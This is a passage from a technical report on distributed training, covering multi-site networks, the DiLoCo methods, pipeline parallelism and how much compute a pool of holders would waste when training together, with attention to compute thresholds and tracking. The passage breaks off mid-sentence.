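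The data and batch size give about 1.8 million steps, or 4.8 seconds per step in a 100-day run. Sevilla and Troynikov allow 250 milliseconds of each step for synchronisation, about 5%. At 16 bits per value, the gradients come to about 1.15 petabits. The formula's factor of 2 drops out because traffic goes round the ring in both directions, which halves the load in each. Sending the gradients takes about 190 milliseconds and the light's travel time adds another 24, for a total of about 214 milliseconds, which is within the limit. Even if the sites did no computing while they synchronised, the run would take at most five days longer.

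They estimate that the network would cost $410 million, of which $290 million is for the fibre and its installation and $120 million is for switches. Building the data centres would cost about $90 billion and the computers another $150 billion, so the network would add less than 1% to construction costs.

That budget looks too low because it leaves out the transceivers that turn electrical signals into light and back. Each link would need 7,500 channels with a transceiver at both ends, or about 345,000 transceivers around the ring. At a guessed price of $10,000 each, they would cost about $3.5 billion, several times as much as everything else in the network. That is still only about 4% of the construction cost, so the network remains affordable.

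Bandwidth on this scale would also be new, as a single link would have a third of the capacity of Azure's whole network. Sevilla and Troynikov add that these particular plants probably couldn't all spare so much power, and they assume that developers have already worked out how to coordinate chips within each site. But they deliberately chose a demanding case by assuming that all the compute goes into ordinary training on text. Much of it would probably go into synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which are easier to spread across sites.

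Sevilla and Troynikov conclude that the run is technically feasible, but they expect companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get the power. Using several sites requires more permits, adds points of failure and complicates the software. A single campus can also run any training method, including future ones that need more communication. Sevilla and Troynikov expect companies to link sites mainly for runs that need more than 10 gigawatts.

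### What developers have disclosed

Google has given the clearest account of training across data centres. The paper *Gemini* reports that Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, on chips in several data centres. Google split the model within each large group of chips and used data parallelism between groups. Its network was fast enough for all the groups to synchronise at every step, and the largest training job spent 97% of its time on useful work. Google trained Gemini 2.5 similarly, on several groups of 8,960 chips in multiple data centres.

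Google has not disclosed the distances between the buildings. Sevilla and Troynikov estimate that Gemini 2.5 used between two and twenty of these groups, and suspect the buildings were close together, perhaps on one campus. There is less evidence about OpenAI. Kryś and colleagues rely on the company's launch video for their account of GPT-4.5, and the distances are also unknown.

According to Sevilla and Troynikov, NVIDIA ran a test in May 2025 in which it trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. StorageReview reports that training ran at more than 96% of the speed that perfect scaling would have given. This is probably the best public evidence that distance alone slows training only slightly, though it was not a full training run.

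Microsoft designed its Fairwater data centres to work together from the start. The Atlanta site began operating in October 2025, and the next month Microsoft announced that a dedicated fibre network connected it to the first Fairwater site, in Wisconsin. GeekWire puts the distance at roughly 700 miles (1,100 km). The network combines new cable with fibre that Microsoft had bought years earlier. Russinovich said that training across regions had become necessary because the largest models now need the infrastructure of several data centres.

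Microsoft was still building its first Wisconsin data centre at the time of the announcement and finished it in June 2026, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026). Microsoft's two announcements do not name any model trained across both sites. The system they describe can also give each site a different job, such as generating synthetic data at one and training at another, so the connection alone doesn't show that Microsoft uses data parallelism over the full distance.

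Smaller companies can now buy similar connections. In October 2026 the cloud company WhiteFiber began selling a service, Continuum, that joins two data centres 83 km apart into one cluster. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, reports a capacity of 136 terabits per second over 12 strands of dark fibre from the network company Zayo. A signal takes 0.9 milliseconds to go there and back. DriveNets, which supplied the network technology, says in its case study *Scale-across AI* that both sites are in Georgia and that this is the first commercial deployment of its kind.

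Haim explains in *Inside WhiteFiber’s long-distance scale-across deployment* that the main engineering problem was lost data. When chips all send their results at once, they can overload a switch, which discards some of the data and leaves chips idle until it is resent and arrives. Switches can signal the senders to slow down, but the signal takes time to travel. At full capacity, about 15 more gigabytes would enter the link during one round trip. DriveNets therefore put switches with unusually large memories at the ends of the link to hold the excess until the senders slow down.

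Haim reports that training ran at close to single-site speed, even with the form of parallelism that requires the most communication. DriveNets has an interest in this result, so independent measurements would be valuable. The claim is at least plausible for data parallelism, because the link could carry all 32 terabits of the trillion-parameter example in about a quarter of a second.

### Pooling between a few large holders

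All these examples involve one company's training run, but the same method would work for several owners who agree to run the same program. Suppose three holders have 17,000 H100s each. In 100 days at 40% utilisation, each can perform 5.8×10^25 operations, which is below California's threshold, but together they can perform 1.7×10^26, which is above it. If the links between their sites had Continuum's capacity, synchronisation would take just over 1% of each 20-second step, even if all computing paused during it.

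Splitting the training across sites wouldn't reduce the model's quality, because sites that combine their gradients after every batch make essentially the same update as one large data centre would with the same data. The pool's effective compute is therefore the full 1.7×10^26 FLOP, though training takes longer. The sites don't need to be the same size, because the operator can divide each batch in proportion to their computing power.

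The cost of fibre per chip depends heavily on how many chips it connects. According to Sevilla and Troynikov, new underground fibre costs about $53,000 per kilometre to install, almost regardless of its capacity. Installing their 4,800 km ring for 3.7 million chips would cost about $70 per chip. If the thirty small holders were spread over the same distance, they would pay about $5,000 for each of their combined 51,000 chips. Three large holders that needed only two 83 km links would pay about $170 per chip. This helps to explain why *GeoPipe* calls dedicated networks between data centres too expensive to be practical, while Sevilla and Troynikov find them cheap. Small holders would probably have to lease existing fibre or use methods that need less bandwidth.

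A pool might also do better without its weakest members. *GeoTrain* (2026) simulates three sites and lets software plan how to divide a training job among them. When the connections were slow, the software put the whole job on one site, and it used several only as bandwidth increased. In a separate test of latency, it always left out the site with the weakest chips and the worst connections. A holder like that would contribute nothing to the pool despite having an unused allowance.

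Outsiders can find out about dedicated fibre fairly easily because it usually involves large contracts with a few suppliers. IEEE ComSoc's *Lumen launches Multi-Cloud Gateway (MCGW) and expands metro fiber network* (2026) reports that the fibre company Lumen has signed roughly $8.5 billion of private network deals with customers including Amazon and Meta. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel puts Microsoft's fibre deals at more than $10 billion. Zayo publishes its new long-distance routes city by city. Epoch AI considers compute joined by dedicated fibre easy to track, and relatively easy to regulate as long as only a handful of big companies can afford it. Continuum weakens that condition somewhat because it runs on a dozen leased strands and any business can buy the service. Zayo still knows who leases the strands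 and which buildings they connect, but a lease doesn't show whether two holders are training a model together or just copying files.

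## Training over slow connections: the DiLoCo family of methods

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, lets holders without dedicated fibre exchange updates every few hundred steps instead of at every step. Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in *DiLoCo* (2023). The method adapts federated learning, in which devices such as phones each train a copy of a model on their own data and share only the resulting changes. Later versions send less data, send it while computing continues, and keep working when sites fail or run slowly. Other methods split the model itself between participants, but these suit people with a few chips each better than they suit the thirty holders.

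### How DiLoCo works

DiLoCo divides the chips into *workers*. Connections within a worker are fast and connections between workers are slow, so each of the thirty holders would be one worker. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. All workers start the round with the same parameters.
2. Each worker trains its copy for H steps on its own share of the data, using an ordinary *optimiser* (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters).
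3. Each worker calculates how far its parameters have moved since the start of the round and sends out the difference.
4. A second, "outer" optimiser applies the average difference to the shared parameters, and the next round starts from the result.

In symbols, one round is

Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ

Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) / k

m′ = βm + Δ

θ′ = θ − α(Δ + βm′)

Here θ stands for the shared parameters at the start of the round, θᵢ for worker i's parameters after its H steps, and k for the number of workers. Δᵢ is worker i's change, known as its *outer gradient*, and Δ is the average change. The momentum m starts at zero and is a running total of past averages in which older rounds count for less. The number β sets how slowly older rounds lose influence, α sets the size of the outer step, and a prime marks an updated value. Douillard and colleagues used β = 0.9 and α = 0.7. Their inner optimiser was AdamW,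 the usual choice for language models, and their outer optimiser was a standard method called Nesterov momentum.

If Δ were the same in every round, momentum would build m up to 10Δ, and the shared parameters would move by 7Δ per round. Changes that keep reversing direction mostly cancel out. Outer optimisers without momentum performed poorly in the experiments. With α = 1 and β = 0, the formula reduces to a plain average of the workers' parameters. With H = 1 as well, and the simplest inner optimiser, DiLoCo becomes ordinary data parallelism.

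The workers don't exchange anything else. Each worker stores AdamW's two running averages per parameter locally. Sharing them would have tripled the traffic without significantly improving the model.

In the main experiment, eight workers trained a model with 150 million parameters on web text. The model had already trained for 24,000 steps, and each worker trained it for another 64,000, in 128 rounds of 500 steps. Douillard and colleagues gave the workers text on different subjects to make the test harder. They measured *perplexity*, which is how uncertain the model is about each next token, so lower is better.

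| Training after the first 24,000 steps | Compute | Time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Eight workers, exchanging gradients at every step | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| Eight workers with DiLoCo, exchanging every 500 steps | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One worker, taking eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did slightly better than constant exchange with a five-hundredth of the communication. But constant exchange is a fairly weak baseline here, because it used batches eight times the normal size, and a model learns less from each example when batches are large. The run in the last row used the same compute for more updates with normal batches, and it beat both. Some of DiLoCo's advantage probably also comes from the outer optimiser, which improved the model even with only one worker and nothing to combine.

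Douillard and colleagues also tested several conditions that a pool would face. Raising H from 50 to 1,000 cut communication to a twentieth and increased perplexity by only 2.9%. When each worker's update had a 50% chance of being lost, perplexity rose by 2.1%. The timing of the compute hardly mattered. Starting with four workers and finishing with eight gave about the same result as the reverse. A holder could therefore join a pool halfway through or leave early without wasting the others' work.

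The results with more workers are less encouraging. Perplexity fell from 15.18 with four workers to 15.02 with eight and 14.91 with sixteen, but was 14.96 with sixty-four. Every worker took the same number of steps, so the run with sixty-four workers used four times as much compute as the run with sixteen and gained nothing from it. If the same were true of large models, nearly half of the thirty holders would be contributing very little. The model was tiny, though, and Douillard and colleagues expected larger models to lose less when workers combine their changes.

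### Why averaging works and why it gets worse

Averaging the parameters of two separately trained neural networks usually produces a useless network. The two can do the same calculation with their internal units in a different order, so the average mixes unrelated parameters. DiLoCo avoids this by starting every worker from the same parameters in each round and combining the copies before they have changed much.

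A comparison with data parallelism shows what is lost. Suppose the inner optimiser is plain gradient descent, which moves the parameters by a fixed fraction η of the gradient at each step. The average change after H steps is then

Δ = η × Σₕ (1/k) Σᵢ gᵢ(θᵢₕ)

where gᵢ(θᵢₕ) is the gradient worker i computes at step h, from its own data and its own current parameters. The formula for data parallelism is identical, except that all workers compute their gradients at the same parameters, θₕ. While the copies are close together, the two sets of gradients are almost equal, and so are the results. As the copies drift apart, each worker's gradients become less relevant to the shared model. AdamW rescales the gradients, so for DiLoCo this is only an approximate picture.

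*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) also concludes that more local steps leave the average less well aligned with the update that tightly synchronised training would produce. In the 2023 experiments, however, the workers' changes became more similar to each other with more local steps. Both findings can be true because a long round averages out the noise of individual batches. This makes the workers' changes more similar, but their shared direction may differ somewhat from the one tightly synchronised training would have taken.

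Adding workers causes a further problem. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo team (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, found that different workers' outer gradients are almost at right angles to each other. If M changes each have length R and are at right angles, the length of their average is

√(M × R²) / M = R / √M

For thirty holders this is about 0.18R, so more than 80% of the distance each holder moves cancels out. Much of what cancels is noise, which averaging is meant to remove. But the shared model also takes shorter steps as the pool grows, so the operator has to retune the outer optimiser whenever the number of workers changes. To fix this, the team averages the lengths and directions separately and then multiplies the two averages, which keeps the step the same length for any number of workers. With sixteen workers, using this method for most of the model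 raised the average score from 52.7 to 54.5 on text tests and from 28.2 to 33.6 on image tests.

A pool would not have enough compute for many full-size trial runs to find good settings. *DistP* (2026) proposes a way to tune the settings on a small model and carry them over to a large one.

Retuning doesn't fully restore the lost performance. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) trained a 512-million-parameter model with exchanges every 50 steps, dividing a fixed amount of data among different numbers of workers. DiLoCo's loss (the logarithm of perplexity) was 2.81 with eight workers, 2.87 with sixteen and 2.93 with thirty-two, compared with 2.69 for data parallelism. In a real pool, each new holder would add compute, which would make up for at least some of the difference.

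### Streaming DiLoCo

In the original method, every worker sends its whole model at the end of each round and waits for the result. This reduces total traffic, but it leaves the connection idle for most of the round and then overloads it. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) changes what the workers send, when they send it and at what numerical precision.

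In the streaming version, workers send the model in pieces, usually three layers at a time. Each piece still trains for H steps between exchanges, but workers exchange different pieces at different times. They send a 24-layer model in eight pieces, which cuts the peak load to an eighth.

The workers also keep training while a piece is in transit. When the combined version arrives a few steps later, each worker blends it with its own version, which has changed in the meantime. Delays of up to ten steps increased the loss by less than 0.2%. Douillard and colleagues nonetheless recommend no more than five, because longer delays hardly save any more time.

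Finally, they shrink each number exchanged from 32 bits to 4. One bit stores the sign and the other three store a power of two, so each number gives the direction of a change but only its rough size. The receiver adds up the changes at full precision. They found no loss of quality from the compression.

The largest comparison in the Streaming DiLoCo paper, by amount of training data, used a 1-billion-parameter model and 250 billion tokens. Streaming DiLoCo exchanged each piece of the model every 100 steps. It reached a loss of 2.45, the same as data parallelism, while sending 11 terabytes of data instead of 4,418. At 1 gigabit per second, training would have taken 8.75 hours with Streaming DiLoCo and 1,097 hours with data parallelism. With unlimited bandwidth, either would have taken 6.75 hours.

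Most of these experiments had only two workers, which is an easy case. In other tests on a model of the same size, going from two workers to four with the same total data raised the loss from 2.50 to 2.53. DiLoCo also keeps two extra numbers in memory for each parameter, beyond the three that ordinary training needs. The streaming version can keep most of these extra numbers in cheaper memory outside the AI chips, because it uses them for only one piece of the model at a time.

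### A 100-billion-parameter model over 1 gigabit per second

Suppose the thirty holders want to train a model with 100 billion parameters, each has a connection of 1 gigabit per second, and each training step takes 20 seconds. They exchange changes through a coordinator whose own connections can serve all of them at once. By the formula for data parallelism, sending and receiving one full set of 32-bit numbers takes

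2 × 10^11 × 32 bits ÷ 10^9 bits per second = 6,400 seconds

With 4-bit numbers, an exchange takes 800 seconds. A hundred steps of computing take 2,000 seconds, so one exchange every hundred steps can run entirely in the background.

| Exchange | Time for 100 steps | Share spent computing | Calendar time for 100 days of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, at every step | 642,000 seconds | 0.3% | 88 years |
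| 32-bit, once per 100 steps | 8,400 seconds | 24% | 420 days |
| 4-bit, once per 100 steps | 2,800 seconds | 71% | 140 days |
| 4-bit, once per 100 steps, during computing | 2,000 seconds | 100% | 100 days |

Most of the improvement comes from exchanging less often. Lower precision and overlapping then shorten the run from well over a year to 100 days. The run in the last row uses the connection only 40% of the time, so 0.4 gigabits per second would be just enough.

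However, the holders couldn't send the whole model at once, because the exchange would take 800 seconds, or 40 steps, and Douillard and colleagues tested delays of only up to 20 steps. If the holders divide the model into 36 pieces, as Douillard and colleagues do in a simulation of a model this size, each piece takes about 22 seconds and arrives within two steps, well inside the recommended limit. The simulation assumes two workers and steps of 4.9 seconds. In it, sending the model in pieces requires 1.1 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy 95% of the time, compared with 49 for the original DiLoCo and 391 for data parallelism.

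The example depends heavily on the length of a step. At the speeds assumed for the thirty holders, one holder gets through about 22 million tokens in 20 seconds, which is a very large batch for a single worker. With batches of 4 million tokens, a step takes about 3.6 seconds and a hundred steps take six minutes, so the 800-second exchange no longer fits within them. Each holder would need to take about 224 steps between exchanges or get a connection a little over twice as fast. Faster chips make the problem worse because they finish their steps sooner while the amount of data to send stays the same.

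Mixture-of-experts models are also harder to train this way, because the workers have to exchange all the experts even though each token uses only a few. For DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, a 4-bit exchange at 1 gigabit per second would take about an hour and a half.

### Sending only the largest changes

Workers can reduce the traffic further by sending only the largest changes. But if they discard the rest, a parameter that moves slightly in the same direction every round will never be updated in the shared model. The usual remedy is *error feedback*, in which each worker saves whatever it doesn't send and adds it to its next change.

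Sarfi and colleagues built this into a version of DiLoCo called SparseLoCo. In each round, worker i calculates

eᵢ ← βeᵢ + Δᵢ

sᵢ ← Q(Top-k(eᵢ))

eᵢ ← eᵢ − sᵢ

Here eᵢ is the worker's store of unsent changes, Δᵢ is its new change, and β (0.95 in the experiments) makes old entries fade slowly. Top-k keeps only the k largest entries, where k is unrelated to the number of workers. Q rounds these entries to 2 bits, and sᵢ is the message the worker sends. The shared model then moves by the average of the messages, with no outer momentum.

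Suppose a parameter changes by 1 unit per round and the worker sends only entries above 3. The store grows from 1 to 1.95, then 2.85, then 3.71. In the fourth round the worker sends the accumulated change, and the store drops to nearly zero. The shared model therefore receives most of the change, but late.

Earlier attempts to combine DiLoCo with this kind of selection had failed. Douillard and colleagues tried it for the streaming version and found that dropping values hurt the model more than rounding them. Sarfi and colleagues think the outer momentum is the cause, because it keeps changing the few parameters whose updates were sent, at the expense of the others. The store of unsent changes is a running total of past changes, so it can serve as momentum. They tested this by giving each worker its own momentum and regularly deleting the largest entries, as SparseLoCo does. The loss was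 2.761, almost the same as standard DiLoCo's 2.760, whereas removing momentum raised it to 2.868.

The table gives their main results, for a 512-million-parameter model with eight workers. The two DiLoCo-type methods exchanged every 15 steps.

| Method | Share of values sent | Size of each message | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 100% | 1,020 MB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 100% | 512 MB | 2.76 |
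| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 17 MB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 5 MB | 2.79 |

Sending 3% of the values worked better than sending all of them. Sarfi and colleagues suggest that the largest changes interfere with each other less when the workers combine them. The advantage was smaller in a test with a 2-billion-parameter model and sixteen workers, where the loss was 2.36 for SparseLoCo, 2.37 for DiLoCo and 2.34 for data parallelism. With thirty-two workers and exchanges every 50 steps, SparseLoCo's best loss was 2.88, better than DiLoCo's 2.93 but far from data parallelism's 2.69, so selecting the largest changes doesn't solve the problem of drift.

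Error feedback also allows much coarser rounding. Decoupled DiLoCo found that without it, rounding to 4 bits raised the loss by 0.09% and rounding to 2 bits raised it by 32%. In tests by Sarfi and colleagues, rounding to 2 bits with error feedback did no measurable harm, though rounding to 1 bit ruined the model.

For the thirty holders, the saving depends on how they combine their messages. A 17 MB message works out at about 8.6 bits for each value sent, with 2 bits for the value itself and nearly all the rest for identifying its parameter. At that rate, one holder's message for the 100-billion-parameter model would take about 27 seconds to send. But if each holder had to download the other twenty-nine messages separately, that would take another 780 seconds, and the total would be no better than the 800 seconds of a plain 4-bit exchange. To avoid this, the coordinator would need to add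 the messages together first. Even then, the combined update would be much larger than any single message, because the holders choose different parameters and would together have selected a large share of them.

*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes using SparseLoCo to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. Other recent work looks at the timing of communication instead of message size. *AutoLoCo* (2026) adapts how often workers synchronise, where DiLoCo uses a fixed H, and *LACCO* (2026) returns to the problem of communicating during computation.

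### Failures and mixed chips

In all the versions so far, the workers take the same number of steps and exchange changes on a common schedule, so one slow or broken site can hold up everyone. This is a serious weakness for a pool, whose members are likely to have different chips, connections and maintenance staff.

Decoupled DiLoCo removes the common schedule. Each worker trains at its own pace and reports its progress to a central program, the *syncer*. The syncer collects one piece of the model at a time from whichever workers are ready, combines their versions, and sends the result to all the workers. It needs a minimum number of workers to proceed, which can be as low as one. If there is time before the result is due, it waits a little longer so that more workers can take part. A worker that has been away for long gets a recent copy of the model from another worker and resumes training.

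Because workers progress at different speeds, the syncer also weights their contributions:

weight = tokens processed × (tokens processed ÷ steps taken)

The syncer gives a worker more weight if it has processed more tokens since its last update, and if it did so in fewer, larger steps. Calculating the weights requires every worker's token count, and the total token count is D in the formula for the run's total compute, C ≈ 6 × N × D. The pool's operator would therefore already have the figures needed to report that compute to a regulator.

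The Decoupled DiLoCo paper tested the method against simulated hardware failures. It assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, so a system of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. Decoupled DiLoCo with eight workers spent 88% of its chip time on useful work, compared with 58% for data parallelism that drops failed chips and continues with the rest, much as Google did for Gemini 2.5. The 5-billion-parameter models trained by the two methods were about equally good, averaging 69.7 and 69.8 on text tests.

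The thirty holders would gain less from this. On the same assumption, their 51,000 chips would have a failure about every ten minutes. Even at 150,000 chips, the simulated improvement was only 10 percentage points, from 88% to 98%. Differences in speed would probably matter more to the holders.

The team tested those by running eight workers on two generations of Google's chips. The slowest workers were 18% behind the fastest, and the team added another 10% of artificial variation.

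| When the syncer combines the pieces | Share of time spent on useful work | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| When all eight workers have reported | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| As soon as one worker has reported | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| After one has reported, plus a short wait | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

The short wait accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Without it, the syncer usually merged the work of only one worker at a time, and the resulting model was much worse.

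The team also did an actual training run of a 12-billion-parameter model, with eight workers spread over four regions of the United States. Training was about as fast as in one data centre, while data parallelism over the same connections was more than ten times slower. They admit that the comparison is somewhat contrived, since anyone planning to use data parallelism would have reserved more bandwidth. The test is still good evidence that distance need not slow the method down. It is weaker evidence about how the method would work in a pool with many owners, because Google owned all the chips and ran all the software.

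Decoupled DiLoCo still depends on one central program. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), workers mix their parameters only approximately in each round, so their parameters don't match exactly, but the method keeps the differences small. Its results are comparable or nearly identical to DiLoCo's, with less waiting and more tolerance of broken connections. If a pool used a method like this without a coordinator, there might be no single participant with the token counts for the whole run.

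### Splitting the model between participants

Every DiLoCo worker needs enough memory for the whole model. This rules out people with one or two consumer graphics cards, which can hold only a few layers of a large model. These people can instead use pipeline parallelism, which splits the layers among them.

*SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) describes a training pipeline for unreliable machines. Several machines hold copies of each group of layers, and the system sends work through them along temporary, random routes. If one machine drops out, the others take over its work, and machines can move to whichever group is short of capacity. The team used this pipeline to train a language model with 1 billion parameters on cheap cloud chips with connections below 200 megabits per second. The model reused its parameters in several layers, so it did about as much computing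 as a 13-billion-parameter model.

Pipelines become more practical as models grow. If a model's layers become twice as wide, each machine sends twice as many numbers per token but does about four times as much computing, so communication takes up a smaller share of the time. Ryabinin and colleagues call this the square-cube law.

The messages are hard to compress, though. Error feedback works for DiLoCo because a parameter change that arrives a few rounds late is still useful, but an intermediate result belongs to one piece of text and the next machine needs it immediately. Any error also grows as it passes through the remaining layers.

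Pluralis Research designs the model so that its intermediate results are easy to compress. In *Subspace Networks* (2025), Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues restrict these results to a small set of directions, or subspace, so each one takes far fewer numbers to describe. They report up to 99% compression with no loss of quality, and say that machines on 80-megabit home connections matched the training progress of a data centre with 100-gigabit links. According to Epoch AI, Pluralis has used this method, which it calls Protocol Models, to train an 8-billion-parameter model, and has also trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on a network of volunteers.

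Two papers propose other ways to shrink the same messages. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) has the system learn the subspace, and *ResBM* (2026) builds narrow bottlenecks into the model. The developers of IOTA, a decentralised training network, are already integrating ResBM.

None of this would help the thirty holders much. Suppose they divided the 100-billion-parameter model into thirty stages, with 10,000 values per token passing between neighbours. Each holder has 1,700 H100s but would need to run only a thirtieth of the model, so it could process about 34 million tokens per second. The traffic between two neighbours would be

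2 × 3.4×10^7 tokens × 10,000 values × 16 bits ≈ 1.1×10^13 bits per second

or 11 terabits per second. After 99% compression this is still about 110 gigabits per second, over a hundred times what their connections can carry. A home user needs much less bandwidth because a single graphics card processes tokens thousands of times more slowly. The holders also have no need to split the model. Training it with DiLoCo takes about 2 terabytes of memory, and 1,700 H100s have 136.

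Pipelines could still be useful for a pool whose members vary greatly in size. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) applies SparseLoCo separately to each stage of a pipeline, so several pipelines can train copies of one model and exchange only their largest changes. A group of small members could then act as one worker alongside larger members that each hold a full copy of the model.

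Splitting the model also affects who ends up with it. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a method meant to let participants train and run a model together without anyone assembling all its parameters. *Agora* (2026) describes pretraining over the internet that people can join without permission. If a network combined the two, a rule that places duties on whoever possesses the finished model, or on an operator who approves the members, might apply to nobody.

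## How much compute pooling wastes and how large pooled runs have become

The thirty holders lose some of their effective compute because they exchange updates only occasionally. The 1.7×10^26 FLOP they use would produce a model roughly as good as 9×10^25 FLOP would at one site. This is a rough estimate, extrapolated from experiments with at most eight copies. Nobody has published a run by separate owners near this scale. The largest so far used about 4.8×10^23 FLOP, roughly a twelfth of what one holder could use alone in 100 days.

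### What each extra copy costs

The waste can be measured by changing the number of copies while keeping the total compute the same. Charles, Teston and colleagues at Google did this in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), using models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They trained each size with data parallelism and with DiLoCo, using one, two, four and eight copies, and searched for the best settings each time. Copies exchanged changes every 30 steps. Nearly all the models were trained on 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of compute. The total amount of text stayed the same however many copies shared it, so any increase in loss comes from splitting the run.

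They then trained models of 4 and 10 billion parameters with up to four copies, using settings predicted from the smaller models. The table gives the loss for five of the nine sizes. The last column converts the loss with eight copies into extra compute, by a method explained below.

| Parameters | Data parallelism | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies | Compute needed with 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
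| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 | 2.2× |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 | 1.4× |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 | 1.25× |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | 2.220 | 2.230 | not tested | |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.096 | not tested | |

With two copies, the loss was almost the same as with data parallelism, and slightly lower for models with 2.4 billion parameters or more. With eight copies, the loss was 3.9% higher for the smallest model and 1.1% higher for the 2.4-billion-parameter model.

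A difference of 1% sounds trivial, but loss falls so slowly as compute grows that it is quite expensive. For data parallelism, Charles and colleagues found

loss ≈ 18.129 × N^(−0.0953)

where N is the number of parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, training compute is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², so it grows with the square of N. The factor by which a split run needs more compute to reach the same loss is therefore about

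overhead ≈ (loss with several copies ÷ loss with data parallelism)^(2/0.0953)

The exponent is about 21, so a loss 1% higher means that the run needs about 23% more compute.

This comparison slightly understates DiLoCo's extra compute. A single site can also use DiLoCo's outer optimiser, and doing so beat data parallelism at all seven of the smaller model sizes. Compared with that stronger baseline, eight copies of the 2.4-billion-parameter model needed about 1.35 times as much compute, rather than 1.25 times.

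Many developers now train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer takes less compute to run. When Charles and colleagues trained on 4 and 16 times as much text, with up to four copies of the model, the gaps between the methods stayed about the same.

### From copies to effective compute

Epoch AI draws on these experiments to estimate that going from one copy to eight costs about 1.5 times the compute, and extrapolates to about 6 times for 10,000 copies. A simple formula for M copies fits both figures:

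overhead ≈ M^0.195

If every holder trains one copy and all the allowances are equal, then

effective compute ≈ M × allowance ÷ M^0.195 = M^0.805 × allowance

| Holders, each training one copy | Overhead | Effective compute, in allowances | Share of compute wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.14× | 1.7 | 13% |
| 8 | 1.5× | 5.3 | 33% |
| 18 | 1.76× | 10 | 43% |
| 30 | 1.94× | 15.5 | 48% |
| 100 | 2.5× | 41 | 59% |
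| 305 | 3.1× | 100 | 67% |
| 10,000 | 6× | 1,660 | 83% |

About 18 holders must pool their allowances to match a single-site run that uses ten allowances of compute, and about 305 must do so to match one that uses a hundred. The thirty holders' 1.7×10^26 FLOP, divided by 1.94, is equivalent to about 9×10^25 FLOP at a single site. Eighteen holders can spend 10^26 FLOP between them, but it would take 35 to train a model as good as a single site could with that much.

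The formula gives diminishing returns, with the second holder adding three-quarters of an allowance to the pool's effective compute and the thirtieth adding about two-fifths. Each of the thirty still benefits from joining if everyone receives the finished model, since each contributes one allowance and gets a model trained with the equivalent of more than fifteen.

A pool can also reduce the waste by training fewer copies than it has holders. Suppose the thirty holders form ten groups of three neighbours, and each group has fibre fast enough to combine gradients at every step. Each group then trains one copy, so the overhead is 10^0.195, or 1.57. Effective compute rises from 15.5 allowances to 19, about 1.1×10^26 FLOP. The holders' locations therefore affect how good the pool's model is, though whether the gain justifies the fibre depends on the distances.

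### How reliable the estimate is

Using the formula here means extrapolating far beyond the experiments. Thirty copies is almost four times the largest number Charles and colleagues tried. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 1.7×10^26 FLOP would train a model with about 1.2 trillion parameters, 500 times the size of the largest model they trained with eight copies.

The pool would probably also have to exchange changes less often. With 1 gigabit per second and batches of 4 million tokens per holder, the earlier example with 100 billion parameters needed about 224 steps between exchanges, compared with 30 in the experiments behind the formula. A larger model would still need about 224, because step time and exchange time both grow in proportion to the parameters. In separate tests with up to 300 steps between exchanges, Charles and colleagues found that longer gaps raised the loss, though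 less so for larger models.

The main reason to think the formula is too pessimistic is that pooling appears to waste less compute on larger models. Eight copies needed 2.2 times the compute at 35 million parameters but only 1.25 times at 2.4 billion. Epoch's figure of 1.5 lies between the two. A formula based on the 2.4-billion-parameter model alone would have an exponent of about 0.11 instead of 0.195, and would give the thirty holders 1.2×10^26 FLOP of effective compute. However, the improvement may not continue at larger sizes. With four copies, the loss was between 0.26% and 0.29% above data parallelism at 2.4, 4 and 10 billion parameters, so the gap had stopped shrinking. That may be because the two largest models used predicted settings.

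The formula may be too optimistic for large pools because it assumes that every doubling of the number of copies wastes the same share of compute, about 14%. In the experiments, going from four copies to eight wasted more than going from two to four at every model size. For the 2.4-billion-parameter model, going from two to four wasted about 8%, and going from four to eight wasted about 19%. If the waste keeps rising with each doubling, a pool of thirty will do worse than the formula predicts.

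Sarfi and colleagues made one of the few measurements near thirty copies, training a 512-million-parameter model with thirty-two DiLoCo workers, and the result is discouraging. Their loss was 2.93, against 2.69 for data parallelism. If loss responds to compute as it did in Google's experiments, that means an overhead of about six times, which would leave the thirty holders with only 3×10^25 FLOP of effective compute. The overhead was already high with eight workers, at 2.5 times by the same conversion, against 1.4 in Google's tests at a similar size. Part of the difference may come from their longer gap of 50 steps between exchanges. But going from eight workers to thirty-two multiplied the overhead by another 2.4, when the formula predicts 1.3.

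Even the exponent depends on how one reads the data. Charles and colleagues fitted a single formula to all their DiLoCo runs:

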